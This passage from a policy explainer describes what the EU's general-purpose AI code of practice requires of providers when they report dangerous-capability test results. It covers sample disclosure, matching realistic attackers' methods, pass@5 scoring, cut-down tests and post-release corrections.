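The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but it has more legal weight. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires providers of the most advanced models to give the EU's AI Office a report with all the test results relevant to serious risks, and to explain how they ran and scored each test.

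The relevant measure doesn't specifically mention the number of items or runs, although an adequate description of a test should include both. It requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples help show what a test was like, but they are a weak check for cuts. If 10% of the outputs came from runs with a reduced token budget, five random samples would include at least one of them only 41% of the time. The samples also can't include runs that never started, because those runs have no outputs.

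The code is stricter about weak testing. Companies must try to match the methods that realistic attackers would use, for example by adjusting the computing power available to the model. Their testing teams must have enough compute for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower a score. A company that cut attempts or token budgets far below what an attacker could use would probably not meet these requirements, even if it disclosed the cut.

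Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checks eight developers' reports against the requirement that tests match attackers' methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scoring in some weapons-related tests. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% success rate per attempt would pass 83% of the time, so readers need to know whether a score is based on one attempt or five.

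No rule yet sets how far evaluators may reduce a test to save money. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open research question whether using versions of a test that need less compute is good practice. In its guide, the network asks evaluators who adjust a test between runs to record what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results.

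The EU code also covers errors that a company finds after release. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because the risk assessment seems materially inaccurate. A company would probably have to update its report if it learned that an important safety test had covered 100 requests instead of 1,000. It must finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time", explain the change in a dated changelog, and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. It can provide that access through a secure channel, so the public may never see the correction.
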